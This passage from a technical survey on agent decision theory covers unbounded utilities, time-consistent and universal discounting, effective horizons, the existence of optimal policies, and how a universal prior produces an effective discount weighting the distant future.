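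Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the bets don't show the agent to be irrational. They compare the case to an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, which would be a disaster. Whatever else she takes, one more piece is always better, so no finite number is best, but she should still choose a finite number. Similarly, an agent that can commit itself in advance should accept finitely many of McGee's bets. If it has to decide on each bet separately and can't influence its later choices, it may lose without having made any irrational decision.

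*Trust in Bayes* defends unbounded utility in much the same way. Yudkowsky adds that bounded utility has its own puzzles. An agent whose utility is bounded above by 1 could trade 0.50 today for 0.75 tomorrow, then for 0.875 the day after, and never collect anything. Neel Krishnaswami replied in the comments that discounting prevents this endless delay, and also argued that choosing by expected value is reliable only if the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. Someone whose utility function breaks this rule may have defensible preferences, but can't apply ordinary decision theory to them.

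Russell and Isaacs describe a case that the comparison with Satan's apple doesn't cover. Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a separate game of the same kind in exchange for hers. The journey costs her $50, so she sets out. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid only $16. Her own is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have made the same decision whatever the other ticket had paid. Unlike Eve, she could have stayed at home, an option that no other strategy was certain to beat. Russell and Isaacs point out that defending each of her decisions as rational when she made it would equally excuse agents who violate expected utility theory in finite cases.

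### Preferences without expected values

Lin's trouble doesn't come from calculating with infinity. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano derives a contradiction without assuming any utility function at all. Let X₀ be a baseline outcome and X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … a sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that X₁ is better than X₀, that a half chance of X₂ (with X₀ otherwise) is better than a sure X₁, and so on. Christiano also assumes a dominance principle: if we replace every component of a lottery by something better, the lottery improves, even if it has infinitely many components. Now consider the lottery

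L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₄ + …

In L, we can replace X₀ with a fair coin flip between X₀ and X₁, X₁ with a flip between X₀ and X₂, X₂ with a flip between X₀ and X₄, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement. The new lottery gives X₀ a probability of ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, X₁ a probability of ¼, X₂ a probability of ⅛, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L is better than itself.

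If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker principle is enough, namely that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a lottery has outcomes that are alternately good and bad relative to a baseline, starting with a good one. Each is more than twice as important as the last, and their probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If we group the outcomes in pairs from the start, the bad outcome outweighs the good one in every pair, so the lottery is worse than the baseline. If we set the first outcome aside and pair the rest, the good outcome outweighs the bad one in every pair, and the first outcome is also good, so the lottery is better than the baseline.

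Christiano thinks that rejecting unbounded utility is the easiest solution, and that someone committed to keeping it might do better to stop representing uncertainty by probabilities. Ignoring small probabilities would violate dominance even for finite lotteries. Treating all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable would make an agent indifferent to an extra dollar in every possible world. Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance, but was still reluctant to do so.

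Several commenters replied that unbounded utility is harmless if very good and very bad outcomes are improbable enough for expectations to exist. But by de Blanc's theorem, an agent with a universal prior and a computably unbounded utility function has no policy with a finite expected utility, so requiring one would exclude every option it has. There are rigorous theories with this kind of restriction. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extends Leonard Savage's derivation of expected utility to unbounded utilities, allowing any probability distribution with a finite mean. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* also modifies Savage's axioms to permit unbounded utility.

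A similar problem affects the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's remark that anyone who offers a St. Petersburg game must be lying about the size of their bank. Goodsell answers that the offer need not be reliable. The expectation is undefined even if the probability of payment falls as the prize grows, as long as it falls slowly enough. It does so under a universal prior because a program's length depends so little on the size of the number it outputs.

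Goodsell therefore keeps the troublesome lotteries and gives up the principle that Lin violates, the Countable Sure-Thing principle. Under this principle, an option is better overall if it is better given each of a possibly infinite list of mutually exclusive cases that covers every possibility. Goodsell retains the version for finite lists, requires that any two lotteries be comparable, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had found that, with unbounded utility, two lotteries that match in the probability of each outcome cannot always rank equally. Their result assumes that gaining one of two equally good lotteries and losing the other always leaves an agent no better or worse off. Goodsell gives up that assumption and requires matching lotteries to rank equally.

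An agent with a universal prior and unbounded utility could follow Goodsell's theory without contradiction, but the theory gives it little guidance. The theory ranks one policy above another if it is at least as likely to exceed each level of utility and more likely to exceed at least one. For most other pairs of policies with infinite or undefined expectations, the axioms imply that a ranking exists but don't determine it.

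## What the choice of discount changes: consistency, planning horizon and the existence of a best policy

If per-step values are bounded, every summable discount keeps expected utility finite. The weights may be 0.95^t, 1/t², or 1 for the first thousand steps and 0 from then on. Finiteness doesn't help us choose between these discounts, but they lead to very different behaviour. Some ways of discounting make an agent abandon its own plans, and some make it ignore almost everything more than a few dozen steps away. Without a discount, an agent may have no best policy at all, even if its utility is bounded. (A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history so far.)

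### Plans that reverse themselves

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an everyday example of people reversing a plan. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100, although only the wait for the two payments has changed.

Some discounts produce this behaviour. Suppose a reward n days away has weight 1/(1 + n), which is called hyperbolic discounting. At the start, the later payment is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and the earlier one 100/31 ≈ 3.23, so the agent plans to wait. After 30 days, the later payment is worth 110/2 = 55 and the earlier one 100, so the agent takes the $100. With the weights γ^n, each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the agent compares 110γ with 100 on every day and never changes its mind. It waits if γ is above 10/11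 and takes the $100 otherwise.

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different list of weights at each age. They prove that the agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if each later list is a positive multiple of the first one over the remaining steps. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. Conversely, if the ratio between two dates' weights changes, the agent will rank some rewards on those dates one way at first and the other way later.

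If an agent weights rewards by their delay from the present, the weights must be exponential for it to keep its plans as time passes. Let d₀, d₁, d₂, … be the weights for delays of 0, 1, 2, … steps. One step later, every future reward is one step closer, so a reward that had weight dₙ₊₁ now has weight dₙ. To keep its plans, the agent needs a single number α with dₙ = αdₙ₊₁ for every n. Each weight is then 1/α times the one before, so the discount is exponential if it is summable. Robert Strotz first proved this in 1955.

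The result doesn't apply if each weight is attached to a fixed date. As time passes, past terms drop out of the sum and the rest keep their weights. Hutter divides the sum by the total remaining weight to keep values on the same scale, but this multiplies every weight by the same number, so it doesn't change the agent's preferences. Fixed-date weights are therefore consistent whatever their shape. With the weights 1/t², for example, $100 on day 30 is worth 100/900 ≈ 0.111 and $110 on day 31 is worth 110/961 ≈ 0.114. So the agent prefers to wait for the $110, both on day 1 and on day 30.

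The same agent would choose differently if the payments came on days 1 and 2, since 100 is more than 110/4. It is consistent, but it doesn't treat all dates alike. Exponential discounting does, because delaying every reward by n steps multiplies all their values by γ^n. Squark remarks in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that a sequence with a first symbol has no such symmetry to preserve, which removes the main reason to prefer exponential weights to 1/t². Consistency is not another reason, because an updateless agent evaluates whole policies once, under the prior, with a single list of weights, so no later list can conflict with the first.

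An agent that does replan at every step can end up with no reward if its preferences are inconsistent over time. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's environments, the agent may collect a single reward, which is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always finds it slightly better to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An agent with the exponential discount γ = 0.95 collects 4/5 at step 4, because any further increase is too small to make up for the delay.

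Lattimore and Hutter show that small inconsistencies do little harm. They bound the loss essentially by adding up the differences between the lists of weights the agent uses at successive ages. So neither rounding errors in an exponential discount nor ignoring everything beyond a very distant step can cause serious trouble.

An agent that knows how its weights will change can also treat its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose it weights rewards at the first three steps by 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it will weight steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1 it can take a reward of 4, which is worth 8, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. By its current weights, these two courses are worth 5 and 9 in total, so it would like to continue and wait for step 3. But at step 2 it will value the immediate 3 at 9 and waiting at only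 6, so it will take the 3. It should therefore expect continuing to be worth only 5, and take the reward of 4 at step 1. This reasoning may have more than one solution. In the environment with the growing reward, the agent that looks two steps ahead could settle on collecting at odd steps or at even steps, which yield 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights.

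### How far ahead an agent looks

Let Γₖ be the total weight of all steps from step k onwards. Hutter defines the effective horizon at step k as the smallest number h for which Γₖ₊ₕ is at most half of Γₖ. All the steps after the next h steps then carry no more combined weight than those h steps.

For an exponential discount, Γₖ shrinks by the factor γ at every step, so the horizon is ln 2/ln(1/γ), rounded up. With γ = 0.95, the formula gives about 13.5, so the horizon is 14 steps at every age. After 13 steps 51.3% of the weight remains, and after 14 steps 48.8%. Leike allows any fraction in place of one half. With γ = 0.95, the next 90 steps contain all but 1% of the weight.

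The quadratic discount 1/(k(k + 1)) is nearly the same as 1/k² but easier to sum. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the sum from step k onwards is exactly 1/k. Half of that sum remains at step 2k, so the horizon is k. The following table includes Hutter's other examples, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Discount | Weight at step k | Γₖ | Effective horizon | Horizon at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
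| Cut-off after step m | 1 up to m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | half the remaining steps | about 4,500 if m = 10,000 |
| Exponential | γ^k | γ^k/(1 − γ) | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 14 if γ = 0.95 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | 1,000 |
| Power, with ε > 0 | k^-(1+ε) | about k^-ε/ε | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about 3,000 if ε = 1/2 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k (ln k)²) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 1,000,000 |

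Leike adds a discount between the exponential and the quadratic, whose horizon grows like the square root of k.

An agent with a growing horizon can start out less patient than one with an exponential discount. With γ = 0.95, giving up a reward now for one 100 steps later is worthwhile only if the later reward is at least 169 times as large. With the quadratic discount, this factor falls from 5,151 at step 1 to 1.21 at step 1,000, so the agent becomes more patient as it ages. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing because people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead, and because it avoids choosing one time scale for the agent's whole existence.

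He objects to exponential discounting mainly because of that choice. For any fixed horizon, some task requires a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. A larger γ lengthens the horizon but leaves it finite. An exponential discount is natural, however, if the agent has a constant probability 1 − γ of dying at each step, since the horizon then reflects the agent's actual risk of dying.

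The horizon also determines whether the value an agent assigns to its future, as a fraction of the maximum, converges. Hutter considers the reward sequence 1, 00, 111, 0000 and so on, in which the proportion of 1s tends to 1/2. The quadratic agent's horizon covers more and more runs, so its value converges to 1/2. The exponential agent's horizon eventually fits inside a single run, so its value keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1, depending on which kind of run has just begun.

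### The universal discount

No computable discount with a finite total shrinks most slowly. Given any such discount, a program can find a step where the weight is below 1/4, a later step where it is below 1/16, then one where it is below 1/64, and so on. Adding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … to the weights at these steps raises the total by only 1, but makes those weights more than 2, 4, 8, … times as large as before.

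Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, suggests giving step t the weight 2^-K(t). By Kraft's inequality, these weights sum to at most 1.

Up to a constant factor, this universal discount is at least as large as every computable summable discount. Let dₜ be positive computable weights whose total is at most C. For each t, choose a length ℓₜ such that 2^-ℓₜ lies between dₜ/(4C) and dₜ/C. The numbers 2^-ℓₜ sum to at most 1, so the memory allocation method described earlier can assign a codeword of length ℓₜ to each t, one after another, without any codeword being the beginning of another. A fixed program of some c bits can repeat this allocation and turn each codeword back into its t. Hence K(t) ≤ ℓₜ + c, and

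2^-K(t) ≥ 2^-c dₜ/(4C) for every t.

The constant depends on the discount dₜ but not on t. By the previous argument, no computable discount has this property, so the universal discount can't be computable. An algorithm can only approximate the universal discount's weights from below, which is enough for Leike and Hutter's analysis of AIXI. Leike's later assumptions require a computable discount, so they exclude the universal discount.

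For most t, the weight is at most 1/t, and it is never below a constant times 1/(t (log t)²), so it resembles the near-harmonic discount but is much less regular. Step 2^1000 has a very short program, while a typical step near 2^100 needs about 100 bits. An agent with this discount therefore cares far more about step 2^1000, although it comes much later. A commenter on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* objected to such weights, doubting that the moment 3↑↑↑3 seconds after the beginning deserves much more concern than a random moment of similar age.

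Hutter states without proof that the effective horizon of this discount grows faster than any computable function. A short argument shows that no computable function can be an upper bound for it:

1. Suppose the horizon at step k were never longer than g(k), for some computable function g. Start at step 1 and jump ahead by g(1) steps, then by g of the new position, and so on. (If g is ever 0, replace it by 1.)
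2. Each jump covers at least one full horizon, so it at least halves the remaining weight. After i jumps, no more than 2^-i remains.
3. The position n reached after i jumps can be computed from i. A program for n therefore needs at most log i + 2 log log i bits plus a constant, and step n alone has a weight of at least a constant times 1/(i (log i)²).
4. For large i, this is more than 2^-i, which is a contradiction.

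The same calculation limits how often the horizon can be short. At most about log i + 2 log log i + c of the first i jumps can halve the remaining weight, where c is a constant.

Hutter prefers the universal discount to power discounts because it limits the agent's foresight least. The universal discount can also reproduce more impatient behaviour, because an agent that uses it with rewards that shrink over time acts like one with a steeper discount and rewards that don't shrink. Bounded rewards can't grow enough to make up for a discount that gives the distant future too little weight.

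### Finite values without a best policy

Even if every policy has finite expected utility, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can claim a reward once, at any step t, and receives 1 − 1/t with no discount, so its utility always lies between 0 and 1. Claiming the reward one step later is always better, but never claiming it is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter use this example to show that some well-defined utility functions have no optimal policy.

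The practical loss can be small. An agent that can commit to claiming the reward at step 1,000 gets 0.999, and no policy can improve on that by more than 0.001. Taking the limit of the policies that are best for finite lifetimes is dangerous, however. An agent that lives for m steps should wait until step m to claim the reward, so as m grows it waits longer, and the limiting policy waits forever and never claims the reward.

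Hutter describes a similar case under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". After s consecutive days of work, an agent can take s² days of holiday, and only holidays have value. If it has 110 days to live, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer its life, the longer it works before resting, and in the limit it works for ever and never takes a holiday.

In Squark's button example, utility is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. The problem here is slightly different, because best policies exist. For example, pressing the button at step 5 achieves the maximum of 1. But at every step the agent can reason that waiting does not lower the utility it can achieve, because it can still press later. If it always reasons this way, it never presses and gets the minimum of 0.

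This is the procrastination paradox. Yudkowsky's December 2013 workshop note *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a related theorem about infinite chains of mathematical theories in which each theory proves the next one sound. All the theories in such a chain hold only in nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "somebody eventually presses the button" may be true only because the press occurs at one of these extra numbers, which corresponds to no actual time.

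### Continuity and the existence of an optimum

Squark traces the paradox to a jump in the utility function. The histories in which the agent presses the button only at step 1, only at step 2, and so on agree with the history of no presses for longer and longer, so they converge to it. Each of them has utility 1, but the limit has utility 0. The reward 1 − 1/t has the same defect, since the utilities approach 1 but the limit has utility 0.

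A continuous utility function has no such jumps. For every history, the range of utilities among all histories that share its first n symbols must shrink to zero as n grows. Bounded per-step values and a summable discount ensure this if the value at step t depends only on what has happened by then. If per-step values lie between 0 and b, two histories that agree for the first n steps can differ in utility by at most bΓₙ₊₁, which tends to 0. The glider maximiser's per-step values are unbounded, but its utility is also continuous because the value at each step has a limit, and the discounted limits have a finite sum.

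If there are also finitely many actions and perceptions at each step, a best policy exists. To prove this, take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. Since there are finitely many first actions, infinitely many of these policies share one. Among those, infinitely many also respond in the same way to every first perception, and so on for later steps. The shared choices define a limit policy. For every n, it agrees over the first n steps with policies arbitrarily far along the sequence, so its expected utility differs from theirs by at most bΓₙ₊₁. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the limit policy attains the supremum.

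Lattimore and Hutter express this more abstractly. They define the distance between two policies by the first step at which they can differ, and show that the space of policies is compact, so sequences like the one above have convergent subsequences. A continuous function on a compact space has a maximum. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for a version of AIXI that allows any continuous utility function.

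Without the restriction to finitely many actions, a best policy may not exist. For example, an agent that can name any whole number n and immediately receive 1 − 1/n has no best choice, even if the world ends after one step.

Lattimore and Hutter also state their theorem for weights without a finite total, provided that the expected value still to come tends to 0 under each policy. This condition is too weak to guarantee a best policy. The reward 1 − 1/t satisfies it, because an agent receives nothing more after claiming the reward and nothing at all if it never claims it. But there is no best policy, because claiming later always gives a larger reward. The proof needs the value still to come to tend to 0 at least as fast as some rate common to all policies. A summable discount guarantees this, but the stated condition doesn't.

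Squark assumes only that the utility function is upper semicontinuous, a weaker condition than continuity under which utility may jump up in the limit but never down. This is enough to prove that a best policy exists, because the limit policy only has to be at least as good as the policies that approach it. For example, suppose a button destroys everything, and utility is 1 if nobody ever presses it and 0 otherwise. Histories in which the button is pressed later and later are all worth 0, but their limit, in which it is never pressed, is worth 1. The function is not continuous, but there is still a best policy, which is never to press the button. Upper semicontinuity permits the goal that a disaster never happens, but not the goal that something good happens eventually, with no deadline or discount. Squark claims that the condition resolves the procrastination paradox in Yudkowsky's precise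 sense, but doesn't give the proof.

### Learning to act well

Even if a best policy exists, an agent that doesn't know its environment may never learn to do as well. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, published in February 2026, presents an agent that predicts the discounted rewards that will follow each action over a fixed number of steps, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability it acts at random. If its hypotheses include the correct predictor and its settings are suitable, then with probability 1 the value of its future eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum.

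The main proof assumes exponential discounting. An appendix extends it to every discount for which each weight is eventually at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the previous weight. The effective horizon is then bounded, because the same number of steps captures almost all of the remaining weight at every age. The discount 1/t² doesn't qualify because the ratio of successive weights tends to 1, and its effective horizon keeps growing with age.

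But a bounded horizon can also discourage learning. Hutter cites results on an agent that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. For every exponential discount, an agent that maximises its expected discounted winnings may stick with the worse machine for ever, because the benefit it expects from further tests is smaller than the winnings it would give up now. With the quadratic discount, that benefit counts for more as the agent gets older, and its performance approaches that of an agent that knows the odds. The model-free agent also has a bounded horizon, but its random actions keep it testing, so it avoids getting stuck.

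## Recurring stretches of history and the discount they produce

As Squark argued in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an agent with a universal prior and the discount γ = 1/2 still cares about the distant future, because a good day at step 1,000 of one infinite sequence comes at step 1 of another. The day counts for only 2^-1000, or about 10^-301, in the first sequence, but for 1/2 in the second.

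The post states the argument in a few lines but does not derive it. Working it out gives a formula for the effective weight of each step and shows which agents the argument applies to.

### Deleting the beginning of a history

Suppose a program p prints an infinite history x, with one symbol per step. A longer program can run p, discard the first k symbols and print the rest. It consists of:

- instructions for discarding symbols, which take some fixed number c of bits;
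- a self-delimiting program for the number k, which takes K(k) bits if it is as short as possible;
- the program p.

The machine detects where the program for k ends and reads everything after that point as p. The longer program therefore has 2^-c × 2^-K(k) times the weight of p. Deleting the first million steps adds only about 29 bits plus a constant to the program's length. The deleted symbols can be arbitrarily complicated, because the program computes them rather than storing them.

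The same reasoning covers histories that involve chance. Let M_k(y) be the probability that the machine's output begins with y after we remove its first k symbols. This is the sum of M(zy) over all strings z of length k. M_k is a semimeasure, and an algorithm can approximate it from below because it can approximate M from below. A program for M_k needs only k and some fixed instructions. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states dominance in a form that we can apply directly to M_k, and the result is

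M(y) ≥ a × 2^-K(k) × M_k(y),

where the positive constant a is the same for every k and every y.

The argument requires a universal machine. On the toy machine, 0101… has probability 1/4, but 1010…, the same sequence without its first symbol, has probability 0. We could add a deletion instruction by changing the codeword for copying to 1110 and letting 1111 drop the first symbol of whatever the rest of the input prints. The input 111110 would then print 1010…, with weight 1/64. But the input would have to repeat the instruction for each deleted symbol, so deleting k symbols would take 4k bits. A universal machine can do it in K(k) bits plus a constant because its input can contain a short description of k.

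### From deleted beginnings to an effective discount

Let the utility of a history be γv(x₁) + γ²v(x₂) + γ³v(x₃) + …, where the per-step value v lies between 0 and b and depends on what happens at a step but not on when. The table shows how much the first four steps of x count after a program has deleted the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them. The second column omits the factor of 2^-c times the weight of p, which all the programs share.

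| Steps deleted | Weight of the program | Step 1 of x | Step 2 of x | Step 3 of x | Step 4 of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^-K(0) | γ | γ² | γ³ | γ⁴ |
| 1 | 2^-K(1) | deleted | γ | γ² | γ³ |
| 2 | 2^-K(2) | deleted | deleted | γ | γ² |
| 3 | 2^-K(3) | deleted | deleted | deleted | γ |

To find the total weight of step n, we multiply each entry in its column by the weight of the program and add up the results. This gives the effective discount

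d(n) = Σ 2^-K(k) γ^(n−k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The programs are all different, so their contributions to expected utility add up to the shared factor times d(1)v(x₁) + d(2)v(x₂) + d(3)v(x₃) + …. This formula slightly understates the first row, because p can print x without any deletion instructions. Since no per-step value is negative, the other programs in the prior cannot lower the total. If some values were negative, harms would have the same weights d(n) as benefits in these programs' contribution, but the rest of the prior might cancel that contribution.

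A lower bound on d(n) follows from keeping only the last term of the sum, k = n − 1:

d(n) ≥ γ 2^-K(n−1).

This is at least a constant times 1/(n (log n)²) by the earlier bound on K, so the effective discount falls far more slowly than γ^n.

The effective discounts still have a finite sum. Row k of the table sums to 2^-K(k) × (γ + γ² + …) = 2^-K(k) γ/(1 − γ). By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^-K(k) sum to at most 1, so the effective discounts sum to at most γ/(1 − γ), which is the total of the bare discount. Expected utility therefore remains finite.

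The effective discount adds no weight to the prior. M is a sum over all programs, including those that delete the beginning of a sequence, so an expectation under M with the bare discount γ^t already includes every recurrence. The formula for d(n) groups these contributions by the step of x they come from, instead of the step where they appear in the output. Adding them to the expected utility would count them twice.

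### How closely it follows the universal discount

In a footnote, Squark conjectured that the effective discount falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. This is correct in the sense that no computable discount with a finite sum exceeds the effective discount by more than a constant factor. The lower bound already implies this, because the universal discount 2^-K(n) has the same property and K(n − 1) and K(n) differ by at most a constant.

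The effective discount can't be much larger than the universal discount either. A program for k and a program for n − k, together with an instruction to add the two numbers, form a program for n. Hence K(n) ≤ K(k) + K(n − k) + c′ for some constant c′. Writing j for n − k, we get

d(n) ≤ 2^c′ × 2^-K(n) × Σ γ^j 2^K(j), summed over j = 1, 2, 3, ….

The numbers 2^K(j) grow no faster than a constant times j (log j)², while γ^j shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite. The effective discount therefore equals the universal discount up to a constant factor that depends on γ.

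The lower bound hardly depends on the bare discount. Even if utility depends only on step 1, the effective discount of step n is still 2^-K(n−1), because step n of one history is step 1 of another. In a comment on the post, Squark wrote that in this setting, changing γ shifts the balance between the short and long term, but not very strongly.

Hutter's agent has the weights 2^-K(t) only if its designer chooses them, whereas Squark's agent gets them from the prior even if its designer chose an exponential discount.

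On the toy machine with the added deletion instruction, by contrast, k deletions multiply the weight by 2^-4k. With γ = 1/2, the effective discount is less than 8/7 × 2^-n, nearly the same as the bare discount. The slow decline occurs only because large numbers can have short descriptions.

### How much weight the distant future receives

The table compares the two discounts for γ = 1/2. The last two columns are lower bounds that leave out a constant factor.

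| Step n | Bare discount | Effective discount | Effective weight of all later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^-31 | 2 × 10^-4 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10^-301 | 10^-5 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-301,030 | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 0.03 |

At step 1,000, the effective discount is at least a constant times 10^-5, while the bare discount is about 10^-301. The last column falls even more slowly than the effective discount, roughly as 0.7/log n. After step 10^100, the remaining steps still have a combined weight of at least a constant times 0.002.

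Suppose an agent at step 1,000 can produce a benefit at either step 1,001 or step 1,100. Under the bare discount, the later benefit would have to be 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) times as large to match the earlier one. Under the smooth bound 1/(n (log n)²), it would have to be only 1.13 times as large. The actual ratio also depends on how short the descriptions of the two steps are.

The weight of step 1,100 comes mainly from sequences that begin at or shortly before it. The programs that print these sequences compute the first 1,000 steps and then discard them, so the agent's action at step 1,000 affects what they print even though it is not part of the output. An updateless agent takes all these sequences into account when it chooses its policy.

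### Times with short descriptions

Like the universal discount, the effective discount doesn't fall steadily. The exponent 100 takes about 13 bits to specify, so a program of about 13 bits plus a constant can compute 10^100. The step right after 10^100 therefore has a weight of at least a constant times 2^-13 (about 10^-4).

Apart from constants, the step after 10^100 has roughly 10^93 times the weight of a typical step of similar age. There are about 2^332 whole numbers between 10^100 and 2 × 10^100, but fewer than 2^322 programs are shorter than 322 bits. More than 99.9% of these numbers therefore have K(n) ≥ 322, and each has a weight of at most a constant times 2^-322, or about 10^-97.

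Steps near 10^100 also have relatively large weights, because a program can specify them by their distance from 10^100. Specifying a distance of 1,000 takes about 18 more bits, so the step 10^100 + 1,000 has a weight of at least a constant times 2^-31. A typical step near 10^20 has a weight of at most about 2^-66, although it comes much earlier. The weight peaks again at an easily described time, though at a lower level than at the beginning of the sequence, and declines on both sides as slowly as it does after the beginning.

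These peaks exist because M penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time. A program that starts its output at step 10^100 has to compute 10^100 steps before it prints anything. If the prior also divided a program's weight by the time it takes to print its first symbol, the weight of that program would fall by a factor of at least 10^100 and the peak would disappear.

### The size of the constant

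All these bounds contain an unknown constant, which depends on the machine and may be very small. A small constant only delays the point at which the recurrences outweigh the bare discount. If the constant is 2^-100, they do so from about step 115 onwards for γ = 1/2, and from about step 8,300 onwards for γ = 0.99.

The constant matters more when we compare the distant future with the first few steps. If it is 2^-100, all the steps after step 1,000 are guaranteed a total weight of only about 5 × 10^-32, whereas step 1 has a weight of 1/2. Squark's statement that the agent "would still care a lot about the distant future" is then true only compared with an exponential discount. But an agent that exists long after the beginning can't influence the first few steps. When it compares step 1,001 with step 1,100, both weights contain the same factor 2^-c from the deletion instructions, which cancels.

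### Which agents the argument applies to

To remain patient, the agent must take its expectations over the whole prior, without updating on what it observes. Suppose the agent at step 1,000 considers only sequences whose output still contains its observation at that step. This removes precisely the sequences that made it patient, since among the programs built from p, none that produces a remaining sequence has deleted more than 999 steps. In every remaining sequence, step 1,100 comes exactly 99 steps after step 1,001, so its weight is exactly γ^99 times as large. With γ = 1/2, the later benefit must again be 2^99 times as large to compensate.

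*The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015), a sequel to the original post, explains how an updateless agent can use observations without this kind of updating. The agent considers only how to act in universes where it makes certain observations, but it still evaluates each possible policy by an expectation under the original prior.

The utility function must also assign value to a sequence that starts in the middle of a history. Deleting symbols may not be enough. The glider maximiser interprets a sequence using a fixed code for the region it can influence, and this region grows with time. If we delete the first k bits, the code assigns the remaining bits to the wrong cells. A program has to decode the original history, select the region that starts from a chosen cell at time k, and re-encode that region. This takes a fixed number of extra bits, plus the bits needed to specify the cell.

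Squark describes a general method for such cases. We choose a set of programs that transform one sequence into another, including the program that changes nothing. The expected utility is then approximately a sum over these programs, where each term is the expected utility of the transformed sequences multiplied by 2 to the minus the program's length. To avoid double counting, the expectation includes only hypotheses that don't result from applying one of the chosen programs to another hypothesis. The transformations can include deleting the first k symbols or translating between two codes for Game of Life histories. Squark uses the method for translations, and for a further approximation requires that the programs take little computation to run. This would exclude the deletion of 10^100 steps for any agent with realistic computing resources.

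Some utility functions avoid this effect. For example, a utility function might give a history value only if it begins with a particular Big Bang, and only for as long as it follows particular deterministic laws. A sequence that begins at step 1,000 of such a history is worth nothing, unless that step happens to look like the Big Bang. The value at step n therefore counts only at step n, with weight γ^n. This utility function is computable, bounded and continuous, so none of the conditions discussed so far excludes it. Its drawback is that an agent using it must be willing to disregard worlds just like its own that happened to start later.

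The argument doesn't apply to an agent that counts time from its own first observation, such as Hutter's. Its prior includes an environment that begins where another would be after 999 cycles. But the agent has no memory of those cycles there, so it faces a different decision, and choosing well doesn't improve its reward in cycle 1,000 of the original environment. With a discount of γ = 1/2, that reward still has a weight of only about 10^-301.

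A utility function on whole universes can also discount from an event inside the universe, such as an agent's first observation. Suppose that observation occurs at step 5,000. If a program deletes the first 4,000 steps, the observation moves to step 1,000, but an event 1,000 steps after it is still weighted by γ^1000.

### Why this penalty?

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, had proposed something similar before Squark's post. Dai suggested that the value of any part of a universe should be limited by a weight that depends on how much information it takes to locate that part. For example, a universe might last for TREE(100) steps, which is vastly more than 10^(10^100). A moment before step 10^(10^100) would then have a much higher weight than a random moment, because most moments take far more bits to specify. Squark thought Dai was inserting these weights by hand. In Squark's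 version they arise automatically, because part of a universe can itself be regarded as a universe.

Yudkowsky had found it suspicious that later events should have less reality merely because locating them takes more information. Squark disagreed, arguing that without a penalty for remote places "our utility would be dominated by Boltzmann brains". These are observers with false memories that form in random fluctuations. In a universe that lasts long enough, they could greatly outnumber ordinary observers.

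Dai accepted that some penalty was needed, but asked why it should be this one, which gives extra weight to easily described moments such as 3↑↑↑3 seconds after the beginning. The worry about Boltzmann brains doesn't justify this choice, because any summable discount limits the combined weight of the remote future, and most such discounts have no peaks at these moments.

Dai suggested that Solomonoff's weights might only set a limit on how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of reality. This fits the mathematics well, since the universal discount is, up to a constant factor, an upper limit on every computable summable discount, and an agent can choose weights far below it. But if the shift argument applies, choosing a steeper discount has little effect, because the recurrences bring the effective discount back up to the limit.

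Squark offered two pictures to make the weights more intuitive. In one, other universes simulate each universe many times, and the parts that are easy to locate are simulated more often. Dai could not make sense of this. In the other, a universal machine literally runs on random bits, and its outputs are the universes. Periods with short descriptions then often appear at the beginning of an output. Squark added that this was not meant as a deep point.

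### Output and hidden computation

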